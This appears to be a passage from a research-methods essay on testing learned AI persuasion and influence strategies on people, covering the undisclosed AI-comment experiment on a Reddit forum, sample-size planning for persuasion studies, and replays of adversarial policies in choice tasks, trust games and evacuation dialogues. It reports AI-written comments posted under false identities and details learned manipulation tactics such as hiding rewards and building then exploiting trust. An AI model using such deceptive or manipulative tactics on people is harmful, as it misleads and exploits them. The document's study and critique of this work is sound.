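The moderators objected that the researchers had broken the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, had not asked first, and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that it had damaged the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. This harm extends to people who never received an AI reply, and debriefing cannot undo it. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was also dubious, and that poor science is itself unethical.

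The researchers replied that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database. This does not address the false identities, which could mislead readers whatever position a comment took. Disclosure would have made the study unfeasible on a forum that bans AI comments, but other researchers have used informed volunteers to study the broader question of whether AI can persuade people.

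The university at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights at minimal risk, although it issued a formal warning to the principal investigator. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers apologised and said they would not publish the results, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. According to the researchers' summary, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university said the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. That advice was not binding. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

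The committee has said it will review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The moderators told Retraction Watch they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. A researcher who needs live reactions could ask members to volunteer for a separate forum where some replies come from an AI. Volunteers might be warier or more curious than other members, so the result would apply less widely.

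## How many participants are needed

A study with too few participants can miss a real effect or exaggerate one that it finds. Researchers who test a strategy found in simulation are especially likely to recruit too few people, because a large simulated effect makes the effect on humans look easy to detect.

### The basic calculation

To compare two groups of equal size, a study needs about this many people in each:

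*n* = 15.7 × variance / difference²

The variance is the square of the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ. The difference is the smallest gap between the groups' averages that the study should be able to detect. The formula assumes the usual two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and gives 80% power, so if the true gap is that large, four out of five such studies will find a statistically significant effect.

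The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of estimates will pass that point if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

If the outcome is an attitude on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 12-point effect takes 68 people per group. A 3-point effect takes about 1,090 per group, and a 1-point effect about 9,800.

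For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who say yes. If 46% of customers buy the premium plan from the trained shopping assistant and 41% from a neutral one, a study needs about 1,540 customers per group to detect the difference.

An attitude study needs far fewer participants if it asks the same question before and after the conversation. Much of the variation in people's final answers comes from their initial attitudes, and the analysis can remove the part that their first answer predicts. If the two answers correlate at *r*, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number needed to detect a 3-point effect from 1,090 people per group to about 390. A one-off purchase has no such baseline, although past purchases may predict it a little.

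### When the simulated effect sets the sample size

Suppose a learned policy moves simulated users by 12 points and real people by 3. The researchers have seen only the simulated effect, so they recruit 68 people per group and take no baseline measure. Their estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, which gives them about 11% power to detect the real effect.

Most such studies would find no significant effect, and a careless reader would conclude that the strategy doesn't work on people. The rest would exaggerate the size of the effect. With this standard error, an estimate must be at least 8.4 points in magnitude to be significant, which is 2.8 times the true effect. Significant estimates would be about 3.5 times too large on average, and roughly one in 28 would have the wrong sign. Researchers who found a significant effect would also report a transfer ratio of at least 0.7 in magnitude,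 when the true ratio is 0.25.

A researcher who plans a study from simulated effects could plausibly recruit far too few people. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if the simulation inflated effects as much as Park and colleagues' did, typically by a factor of 4.9, the researcher would recruit about 1/24 of the people needed.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several strategies exaggerates its effect further. Suppose a study tests 20 strategies that each have a true effect of 3 points, and measures each effect with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 random draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning strategy will look about 3.7 points better than it is, with an apparent effect of 6.7 points.

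The same thing happens when researchers pick a policy by its simulated effect. Running more simulated conversations reduces the random error but not the simulator's own errors, so the top-ranked policy will tend to be one whose effect the simulator overestimates.

### What effects to expect

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots give a better idea of what to expect from people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade UK adults on 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

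The effect of a conversation ranged from 1.2 points for the smallest model to 11.8 for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In one part of the first experiment, the researchers questioned participants again a month later. The effect of talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of reading a short persuasive message had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0, so the extra effect of having a conversation had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.2.

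Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders. The four experiments involved 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The control condition was an active one, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the effects compared with this control were:

- 4.7 points for ordinary crowd workers
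- 6.9 points for professional canvassers
- 7.2 points for the winners of a persuasion tournament among crowd workers
- 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, and 9.7 after coaching
- about 12.9 points for AI

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

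In September 2026, the researchers ran a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated their political attitudes again 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

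A test of lasting influence therefore needs a much larger sample than a test of immediate influence. Detecting a difference of 1.9 points takes about 2,700 people per group without a baseline, or about 1,740 with a baseline that correlates at 0.6 with an answer given months later. Roughly 69% of the participants in the attitude experiments answered the follow-up, so a study with the same response rate would have to start with about 2,500 people per group to end with 1,740.

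Even the immediate effects are too optimistic for planning most tests of a learned strategy. In both papers, the models were told to persuade, and the headline effects compare them with no persuasion at all. The difference between a system before and after training is likely to be much smaller.

The closest comparison comes from the 2025 paper, in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much each reply would change someone's attitude. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This raised the effect of open-source models by 2.3 points, but raised the effect of models already refined by commercial developers by only 0.6 points.

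The table shows how many people a study would need to detect several of these measured differences, assuming a standard deviation of 25.

| Comparison | Measured difference | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and a neutral chat | 12.9 points | 60 | 20 |
| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 points | 460 | 170 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o and a written message | 2.9 points | 1,140 | 410 |
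| Open-source models with and without the reward model | 2.3 points | 1,820 | 660 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and a basic prompt to persuade | 2.3 points | 1,870 | 670 |
| Commercial models with and without the reward model | 0.6 points | 24,700 | 8,900 |
| Replies with and without personal information about the user | 0.4 points | 53,100 | 19,100 |

The reward model was trained on real people's reactions. A policy trained on simulated users gets less accurate feedback, so its advantage over the untrained system may be even smaller. A 3-point effect is a reasonable planning assumption for a strong strategy, but a single manipulative tactic may well have a smaller one. Changes to a social media feed can have even smaller effects, as in Facebook's contagion experiment.

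The measured effects should inform the sample size but not determine it alone. If a 2-point effect would be enough to justify withdrawing a policy, the study should have enough participants to detect it, even if the researchers expect a 5-point effect.

### What a small pilot can show

Transcripts from a pilot can show whether the policy behaves as it did in simulation, whether participants understand the task, and whether the software assigns and records conditions correctly. If a fault affects one conversation in ten, a pilot with 40 people has a 98.5% chance of containing at least one example.

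Delivery problems are common enough to justify this. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues wanted some AI messages to be as short as the debaters', but some models kept writing more than instructed and others less, so they had to adjust the requested length each day to bring the average close to the target.

A pilot also gives rough estimates of variance and drop-out. If 4 of 40 people leave early, the true drop-out rate could plausibly be between 3% and 24%. If the standard deviation in the pilot is 25, the true value could be between about 20 and 32, so detecting a 3-point effect could require between about 730 and 1,810 people per group. A large earlier study that used the same scale gives a better estimate of the standard deviation. Researchers can also re-estimate the standard deviation partway through the main study, using data from all participants together and without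 looking at the difference between conditions.

A pilot cannot show how large the effect is. With 20 people per group and no baseline, the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points either side of the estimate. If the true effect were 3 points, the estimate would be in the wrong direction in about 35% of such pilots. A researcher who drops strategies that do badly in a pilot will discard many that work, and one who uses an encouraging pilot result to set the size of the main study will recruit too few people.

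### Many conditions and early looks

Tests of learned strategies often compare several policies or tactics at once, and each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 tactics, each result must be significant at 0.25%, which requires 1.9 times as many people per group. Detecting a 3-point effect for any of the 20 would take about 750 people per group even with a good baseline, or nearly 16,000 in total including the control group.

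The expert-persuader study illustrates why a correction for multiple comparisons matters. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated 318 effects for individual human persuaders. At the 5% level, 3 nominally favored the human over AI, compared with about 16 expected by chance alone.

When every tactic is compared with the same control group, that group should be larger than each tactic's group, because its sampling error affects every comparison. A common rule is to make it larger by a factor of the square root of the number of tactics, so with 16 tactics the control group would be four times the size of each tactic's group.

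Researchers can further reduce the number of participants they need by varying several things at once. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the model, the persuasion strategy and the use of personal information independently, so each conversation contributed to several comparisons. This works well for estimating the average effect of each element but is much less efficient for detecting interactions between them. In a two-by-two design, detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes four times as many people as detecting the main effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

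Another approach is to drop weak candidates during testing, then estimate the effects of the remaining ones on new participants. Before the expert-persuader study, 1,154 crowd workers competed over four rounds to persuade people, and roughly the top tenth qualified. In new conversations, these winners had an effect of 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary crowd workers. Using new conversations avoided the upward bias that luck would have given their tournament scores. The gap cannot be attributed to selection alone, because the winners also had more practice and larger bonuses.

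Researchers without new participants can split the data they have. To estimate how persuasive the best combination of model, prompt and training would be, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which conditions would work best in data not used to fit the model. They then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Choosing the best conditions and measuring their effect in the same data would have inflated the estimate.

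Some designs let researchers check the results during data collection and stop as soon as the difference is significant. If they check five times and use the ordinary 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Requiring significance at about 1.6% on each check brings the chance back to 5%. Even then, a study that stops early for a large effect will tend to overestimate it.

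A bandit algorithm assigns a growing share of participants to whichever condition is doing best. This makes sense when the outcome benefits participants, but in a study of manipulation it would assign most people to the most manipulative condition. Dropping the weakest tactics also shifts participants toward more manipulative ones, though to a lesser degree, so the stopping rules for harm have to take priority over finding the strongest effect.

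### Several conversations per person

The number of conversations can make a study look larger than it is. In the expert-persuader study's three attitude experiments, participants had about four conversations each. If each person has four conversations in the same condition and the outcomes within a person correlate at 0.2, then 4,000 conversations with 1,000 people contain only as much information as 2,500 conversations with 2,500 people. An analysis that ignores this correlation will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

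The correlation helps if each person encounters both conditions in random order, because differences between people then cancel out. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two outcomes, a study needs about 545 people in total to detect a 3-point effect, compared with 2,180 split between two groups without a baseline. But an influence strategy may change how people respond to the next conversation, and some strategies are meant to do so. Using a different topic for each conversation reduces this problem when the outcome is an opinion about that topic, but not when the strategy changes something broader, such as how much people trust the assistant.

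Recruiting more people does not make up for too few topics or policies. In the expert-persuader study, the advantage of AI over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. Some of that range is chance, but a study of one issue could still give a precise estimate that doesn't apply to the others. Similarly, a study of one trained policy supports claims about that policy, but a claim about the training method needs several policies from separate training runs, since each run can produce a different strategy.

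### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test can provide evidence that a policy is harmless. Its margin is the smallest effect that would matter, which the preregistered plan should name. Two one-sided tests check whether the true effect is below the margin and above its negative. Because each test allows a 5% error, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between these two limits. A more cautious developer might use a 95% interval, since a false positive here means declaring a harmful policy safe.

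In the expert-persuader study, when Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. This would count as equivalence if the margin fixed in advance were 2 points, but not if it were 1 point.

Coaching also had no significant effect on the debaters, but the estimate was 1.0 point with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5. The interval includes both zero and improvements larger than the same 2-point margin, so it is inconclusive whether coaching helps enough to matter.

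Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true effect is zero, reaching 80% power requires about 17.1 × variance / margin² people per group. A 3-point margin requires about 1,190 people per group, or 430 if the analysis adjusts for a baseline measure that has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. A 1-point margin requires about 10,700 per group, or 3,850 with the same adjustment.

If only an increase would be harmful, the researcher can test the upper limit alone. With a 3-point margin and no baseline, this takes about 860 people, again assuming a true effect of zero. If the true effect is 1 point, the study has to distinguish 1 point from 3, which takes about 1,930 people.

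### Using simulated responses to sharpen a human estimate

Simulated users can reduce the number of participants somewhat, even if their answers are biased. The method is called prediction-powered inference. *n* people take part in the study, and a simulated user predicts each person's outcome from their profile. The simulated user also predicts the outcomes of *N* other people from the same population who do not take part. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, give the estimate of the average outcome in a version called PPI++, which is equivalent to:

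estimate = average human outcome + *λ* × (average prediction for the *N* others − average prediction for the *n* participants)

Suppose participants who talked to the learned policy have an average attitude of 53. The simulated user predicted an average of 61 for them and 62 for a much larger group of other people, so the participants are apparently slightly harder to persuade than the population. If *λ* is 0.5, the estimate becomes 53 + 0.5 × (62 − 61) = 53.5. The simulated user's prediction was 8 points too high for the participants, but this error cancels out because it affects both predicted averages.

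The weight *λ* comes from the data and depends on how well the predictions follow the real outcomes. If they are useless, *λ* will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the ordinary human average. In large samples, the best weight reduces the variance to this fraction of its original value:

1 − *ρ*² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes across individuals. When *N* is very large, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25%, so about 820 participants give the same precision as 1,090 would without the predictions. A correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance by only 4%.

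The method therefore helps only if the simulated user correctly predicts which people will have higher outcomes than others in the same condition. It is not enough to match the group as a whole, as Kirk and colleagues' simulated participants did.

The predictions also have to add information that the baseline measure doesn't provide. A simulated user that knows a participant's first answer may predict the second one well by repeating it, but the analysis already uses that answer. If the predictions have a correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome after both are adjusted for the baseline, the sample needed for a 3-point effect falls from about 390 per group to about 375. The gain could be larger for outcomes with no good baseline, such as a purchase. Researchers estimating a difference between two randomised groups can get most of the gain without extra profiles by treating each participant's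 predicted outcome as another baseline measure.

Benomar and colleagues extend the method to cases where the relationship between predictions and outcomes is nonlinear. They tested their methods on ratings of films, jokes, music and books, using language models to predict each user's ratings from their history, and report that substantially smaller samples were needed. These tests compared ratings of two items by the same person. In most influence experiments, each participant encounters only one condition, so the same reduction may not be possible there.

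Benomar and colleagues propose an asymmetric test for cases where a simulation can predict only the direction of an effect. An ordinary test divides its 5% false-positive rate equally between the two directions. The asymmetric test might assign 4.5% to the predicted direction and 0.5% to the other. In a study with 80% power under the ordinary test, this split would raise power to 87% if the prediction is right and lower it to 59% if the prediction is wrong. The overall false-positive rate stays at 5% as long as the researcher fixes the split before seeing the human results.

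Predicting the wrong direction matters for influence strategies, because a strategy that backfires on people is an important finding. An asymmetric test makes most sense when the simulated users have already correctly predicted the direction of similar effects in people.

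## Replaying a learned policy in choice tasks and games

A learned policy is easiest to replay when people can respond in only a few ways, such as picking one of two squares or deciding how much money to share. The policy then gets the same kind of input from a person as from a simulated user. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained policies to steer behaviour in three such tasks, then replayed them on new participants.

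### From recorded choices to a live adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues call a steering policy an adversary, even when its goal is harmless. They built each one in four steps:

1. They took records of people doing the task in its ordinary form, with no adversary.
2. They fitted a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network has an internal state that it updates after every choice, so it carries a summary of the history. Fitting minimises −Σₙ Σₜ log *π*(*a*ₙₜ), where *π*(*a*ₙₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the choice that person *n* actually made on trial *t*.
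3. They froze the network and used it as the simulated user while they trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled part of the task, such as the timing of rewards, and earned a reward of its own for producing the desired behaviour.
4. They ran the trained adversary on new people.

In the last step, the closed-loop version of the replay, the network tracks each participant instead of making choices. It updates its internal state from the participant's choices and rewards and passes that state to the adversary, which uses it to pick its next action. The replay therefore also tests the network, because if the network tracks a participant badly, the adversary will respond to a state that doesn't reflect the person's actual history.

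An open-loop adversary trains against the same network but receives no information about how anyone responds. It is easier to run, but it can't adjust to the individual.

### Steering a choice between two squares

In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times. A smiley face meant they had earned a one-cent reward, and a sad face meant they had not. Before each choice, a closed-loop adversary decided whether each square would pay out. It tried to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. A reward assigned to the square the participant didn't choose still counted towards the 25, but the participant never saw it.

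*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) is the source of the task, and the network was trained on earlier records of 484 people doing it. The adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, and got 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose it 70% of the time. Measured against an even split, the transfer ratio is (70 − 50)/(76.4 − 50) = 0.76.

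The 50% baseline is an assumption, because Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare these participants with a control group that received the same 50 rewards at random times. If the target was always on the same side of the screen and people slightly preferred that side, their preference would count as influence. Such a preference is unlikely to explain a 20-point effect, but it could change the ratio.

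Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the 6.4-point shortfall may reflect differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who met the adversary. It may also result from how the adversary was selected. The researchers compared 162 candidates, from 18 combinations of training settings at nine points in training, and kept the one that did best against the network, so its simulated score may partly reflect the network's errors.

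To work out what the adversary had learned, the researchers looked at simulated sessions. They identified several tactics:

- It rewarded the target repeatedly at the start, until the simulated user had settled on it.
- It then assigned rewards to the other square when the simulated user was unlikely to choose it, which used up the quota unseen.
- It rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later without much effect on choices.
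- If the simulated user strayed to the other square, it briefly made rewards for the target more frequent.
- Some simulated users tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing. The adversary assigned the other square a reward on the very next trial, when they were unlikely to see it.

This reading is plausible, but the replay tested the tactics only together. The researchers also didn't replay a simpler schedule written by hand, so the result doesn't show that training was necessary. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one such schedule from the Choice Engineering Competition, which gave 3,521 people the same kind of task, each with one of several competing algorithms. The schedule rewarded the target in a regular pattern with growing gaps, and suspended the pattern when people chose the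 other square.

### An adversary trained on the wrong kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also simulated users that followed Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of how rewarding each square was and tending to choose the one with the higher estimate. As before, the researchers fitted a network to 1,000 of these users and trained an adversary against it. With this adversary, the Q-learners themselves chose the target square 73.4% of the time, almost as often as the network fitted to people did with the other adversary.

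When the researchers swapped the opponents, most of the influence disappeared:

| Adversary trained for | Against the network fitted to Q-learners | Against the network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Against the network fitted to people, the adversary built for Q-learners kept only about a third of its advantage over an even split. In the first half of the session, it gave the target a few rewards and the other square none, and this kept Q-learners choosing the target 70% to 80% of the time. The fitted network probably needed more frequent rewards to keep choosing the target. The Q-learners' persistence with so few rewards was therefore largely a simulator artifact, at least if the fitted network models people accurately. The adversary's score against its own simulated users would not have revealed this.

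However, no person faced the adversary built for Q-learners. Dezfouli and colleagues specify in their supplement that the swapped opponents were both fitted networks, so the 58.1% is a prediction from a network that had already overestimated the other adversary's effect on people. Replaying both adversaries on people would have been more informative, since it would also have tested whether the simulation's ranking of them was correct.

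### Inducing errors and winning trust

The second task measured response inhibition, the ability to hold back a habitual action. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which appeared on 10% of trials. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were. It was open-loop, meaning it did not adjust to participants' responses. The researchers fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the rare shapes at random times.

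The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. Only the timing of the rare shapes differed. The adversary spread them across the session but put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more errors. The researchers suggest that bunching them all at the end would have failed, because people would then have had to stay alert for only a short time.

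The study doesn't give a simulated error count to compare with these figures, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. The comparison between conditions is also weakened by the lack of random assignment, since the random-order data had to exist before the adversary did. The researchers also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary pushed some people past that limit, the exclusion removed the participants it had affected most.

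The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of it. A closed-loop adversary played the trustee. The researchers fitted the network to the choices of 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments, then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

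They tested the profit-seeking adversary on 209 people and the fairness-seeking one on 155. The profit-seeker earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fairness-seeker, and the fairness-seeker produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than the other two. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

The profit-seeker made large repayments early, returning up to 75% even when the investor had sent little. It then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fairness-seeker also began by building trust, then adjusted its repayments to the investments. For example, if an investor sent 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with about 20. People who played with it invested more as the game went on.

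Earnings are a poor measure of influence in this game. If an investor sends 10 units every round regardless of what the trustee repays, a trustee who repays nothing earns 30 units a round and one who repays half earns 15. The profit-seeker could therefore earn more than a random trustee without changing anyone's behaviour. A better test would compare how much people invest with the profit-seeker and with a trustee that returns the same overall share but does not time its repayments to build trust.

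### Extrapolation, and a second look at the data

Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their networks, which were fitted to ordinary play, may predict poorly once an adversary creates histories unlike those in the original data. They tried to limit this problem by using small networks, with three to ten units for human data. They suggest refitting the network to the new data and training the adversary again if people don't respond as predicted.

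In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues re-examined the two-square and response-inhibition tasks with networks of only four units, small enough to show how each kind of event affects later choices. They looked at fixed points, the values at which a network's leaning towards a response settles if the same event keeps repeating. In the two-square task, the fixed point after an unrewarded choice of one square moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, from a slight leaning one way to a clear leaning the other. The fixed points after rewarded choices did not change significantly. This suggests that the adversary influenced people mainly through their responses to unrewarded choices, which would fit the tactic of hiding rewards.

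George and colleagues have published two abstracts of this work with conflicting conclusions about its main result. They conclude in one that the adversary altered specific parts of people's behaviour and left others intact, and in the other that it reshaped the whole pattern. People's behaviour after rewarded choices did not change significantly, which favours the narrower conclusion but does not prove that this behaviour was unaffected.

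They also report that a person's baseline fixed point predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, and propose using this to identify people at risk in advance. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, part of that correlation could be a statistical artifact, because people whose baseline estimate is too low by chance will appear to rise the most even if everyone is equally susceptible. Researchers need to test the proposal by predicting who is susceptible before those people encounter an adversary.

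### Votes on a learned rule for sharing money

The same pipeline can serve aims that participants would endorse. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used it to design a rule for sharing money. In each round of their four-player game, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of up to 10 coins each. Players decided how many of their coins to put in a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the rule then divided the fund among them.

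The researchers simulated players by fitting recurrent networks to about 4,000 earlier records of play, and trained the rule to win the simulated players' votes. They then froze the rule and recruited new people. Each person played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in counterbalanced order, then voted on which one to play again for money.

| Rival rule | Votes | Share for the learned rule |
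|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 776 | 66.2% |
| Payout in proportion to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Payout in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on perfectly rational simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

Unlike the two-square study, this one tested both rules on people, the one trained on fitted players and the one trained on rational players. Training on unrealistic simulated players did the most damage where people differed from the rational model. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule trained on rational players neglected the richest player and paid mainly the other three. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the three players the rule favoured. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules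 performed almost identically, and the rule trained on fitted players got 47.9% of the vote.

A rule can win votes by paying people more without influencing their behaviour, so a vote measures only which rule people preferred. The learned rule also gave players an incentive to contribute, since it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. The review *Deep mechanism design* adds that when everyone started with the same amount, the rule overpaid contributors, presumably so that players learned sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

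### Recommending who should be connected

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to increase cooperation in a network of 16 players. In each of 15 rounds, players could keep their money or cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. The policy then recommended adding or removing links between players, who could refuse.

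The simulated players were much simpler than recurrent networks. After the first round, each one cooperated with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*n* + *β*₃*r* + *θ*)))

where *s* is the number of neighbours, *n* the number who cooperated, *r* the share who cooperated and *θ* the player's own disposition. The researchers fitted the formula to human groups from the comparison conditions.

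Across the four conditions, 69.5% of people cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had risen to 77.7% in the 13 groups that played with the learned policy. It had fallen to 42.8% with fixed links, 57.0% with random recommendations and 61.2% with a rule that separated cooperators from the rest. The learned policy instead kept uncooperative players connected to a few cooperative ones, especially in the early rounds. A simple simulated user was evidently good enough here, perhaps because it captured how people respond to cooperative neighbours.

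The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this pattern and tested it on 14 more groups. The rule raised cooperation about as much as the learned policy. The learned policy had also created unusually dense networks, so they tested two rules that produced many links regardless of who had cooperated. Cooperation fell under both, which means density alone did not explain the result.

The study has two limitations. The researchers trained 30 copies of the policy, which all learned similar strategies, but they replayed only one on people. They also fitted the simulated players to the comparison groups, so at least some of those groups must have played before the learned policy existed.

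### Influence learned without a simulated user

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained policies on recorded games between people, with no simulated user. They used a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In one task, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The policy learned to put a plate on the counter near the partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. No recorded pair had done this, but some people had put plates down and others had picked up nearby plates, and the algorithm combined the two behaviors.

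In another task, soup made only from tomatoes earned double. The policy learned to block its partner's way to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes. To check that the extra reward came from influence, the researchers replaced the human with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the policies then scored about the same, so the learned policy's advantage with people probably came from changes in what the people did. Other replays could include a partner like this with very little extra effort.

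The human evidence is limited, however. The same ten people played all the games in both sets of tests, with 30 short games for each policy and kitchen layout. The researchers also point out that teams earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but some of that increase would occur with any partner, because the first soup takes time to make and players improve with practice.

### A replay checklist

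These studies suggest four precautions for anyone planning a replay, including the replays in conversation that come next.

- Frozen weights. Besides the policy, the saved version should include the network that tracks participants and the code that enforces the task's rules. The network's internal state has to change as the participant responds, but its weights must not. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run the saved version on simulated users through the experiment's own software and check that it reproduces the original score.
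- Response delay. A pause while the policy computes its next action can distract participants or make them suspicious. Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversaries for the two-square task and the trust game on a server, but the response-inhibition task moved too fast for that, so they ran its adversary in the participant's browser. The control condition needs the same delay. Games for several people also need a time limit. McKee and colleagues removed players who didn't respond in time, and their groups of 16 ended with 14.6 players on average.
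- Matched participant pools. The people in the replay should come from the same source as those who supplied the training data, and researchers should randomly assign some of them to an ordinary version of the task at the same time. These controls provide a measured baseline. They also show whether the fitted network predicts the new pool as well as the old one. If it does, differences between the pools are unlikely to explain a weaker effect. Koster and colleagues made a similar check before training their rule, using 384 new people in conditions close to those of the final test.
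- Logged internal states. For every trial, the software should record the network's internal state, the probability it gave to each response, the policy's action and what the person did. If the network's predictions get worse in states that were rare in the training data, the policy has probably pushed people beyond what the network had learned. Without these records, researchers will find it much harder to work out why an effect was weaker than expected.

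## Replaying a learned policy in conversation

Participants in Dezfouli and colleagues' first task could only pick one of two squares, but people in a conversation can write anything. When a chatbot urges someone to flee a wildfire, they may ask who will feed the horses. If no simulated user raised such a problem, the policy was not trained to respond to it. Its answer then affects what the person writes next, so within a few turns the conversation can be unlike anything in training.

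Success is also harder to record. Software can log which square a person picked, but someone has to decide whether "I'll go once my husband gets back" counts as agreeing to leave. The participant, an outside reader or a language model may make that decision, and their answers can differ. Some studies avoid this problem by ending the conversation with a choice, such as how much money to donate.

### Choosing a persuasion style in an evacuation

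*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy of the same name for an emergency operator who has to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, the policy picks one of five persuasion styles, and the language model GPT-4o-mini writes the message after reading examples of that style.

DiPS learned from records of an earlier exercise, in which people played the operator and experimenters answered for the residents by selecting recorded lines. It used a form of Q-learning, with a reward of 1 if the resident finally agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. Each training conversation had a single style, the one built from conversations with that resident, so there is no record of how the same resident would have responded to another style. This overlap problem also affects estimates from logs.

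The researchers compared DiPS with two other operators that used the same language model. The zero-shot operator had only basic instructions, and the retrieval operator also saw examples from the earlier conversations, regardless of their style. All three talked to simulated residents, such as a babysitter reluctant to leave without the parents' approval. The researchers then used the same prompts with human participants who played the same characters.

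| Operator | Simulated residents who agreed to leave | Human participants who agreed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| Retrieval | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |
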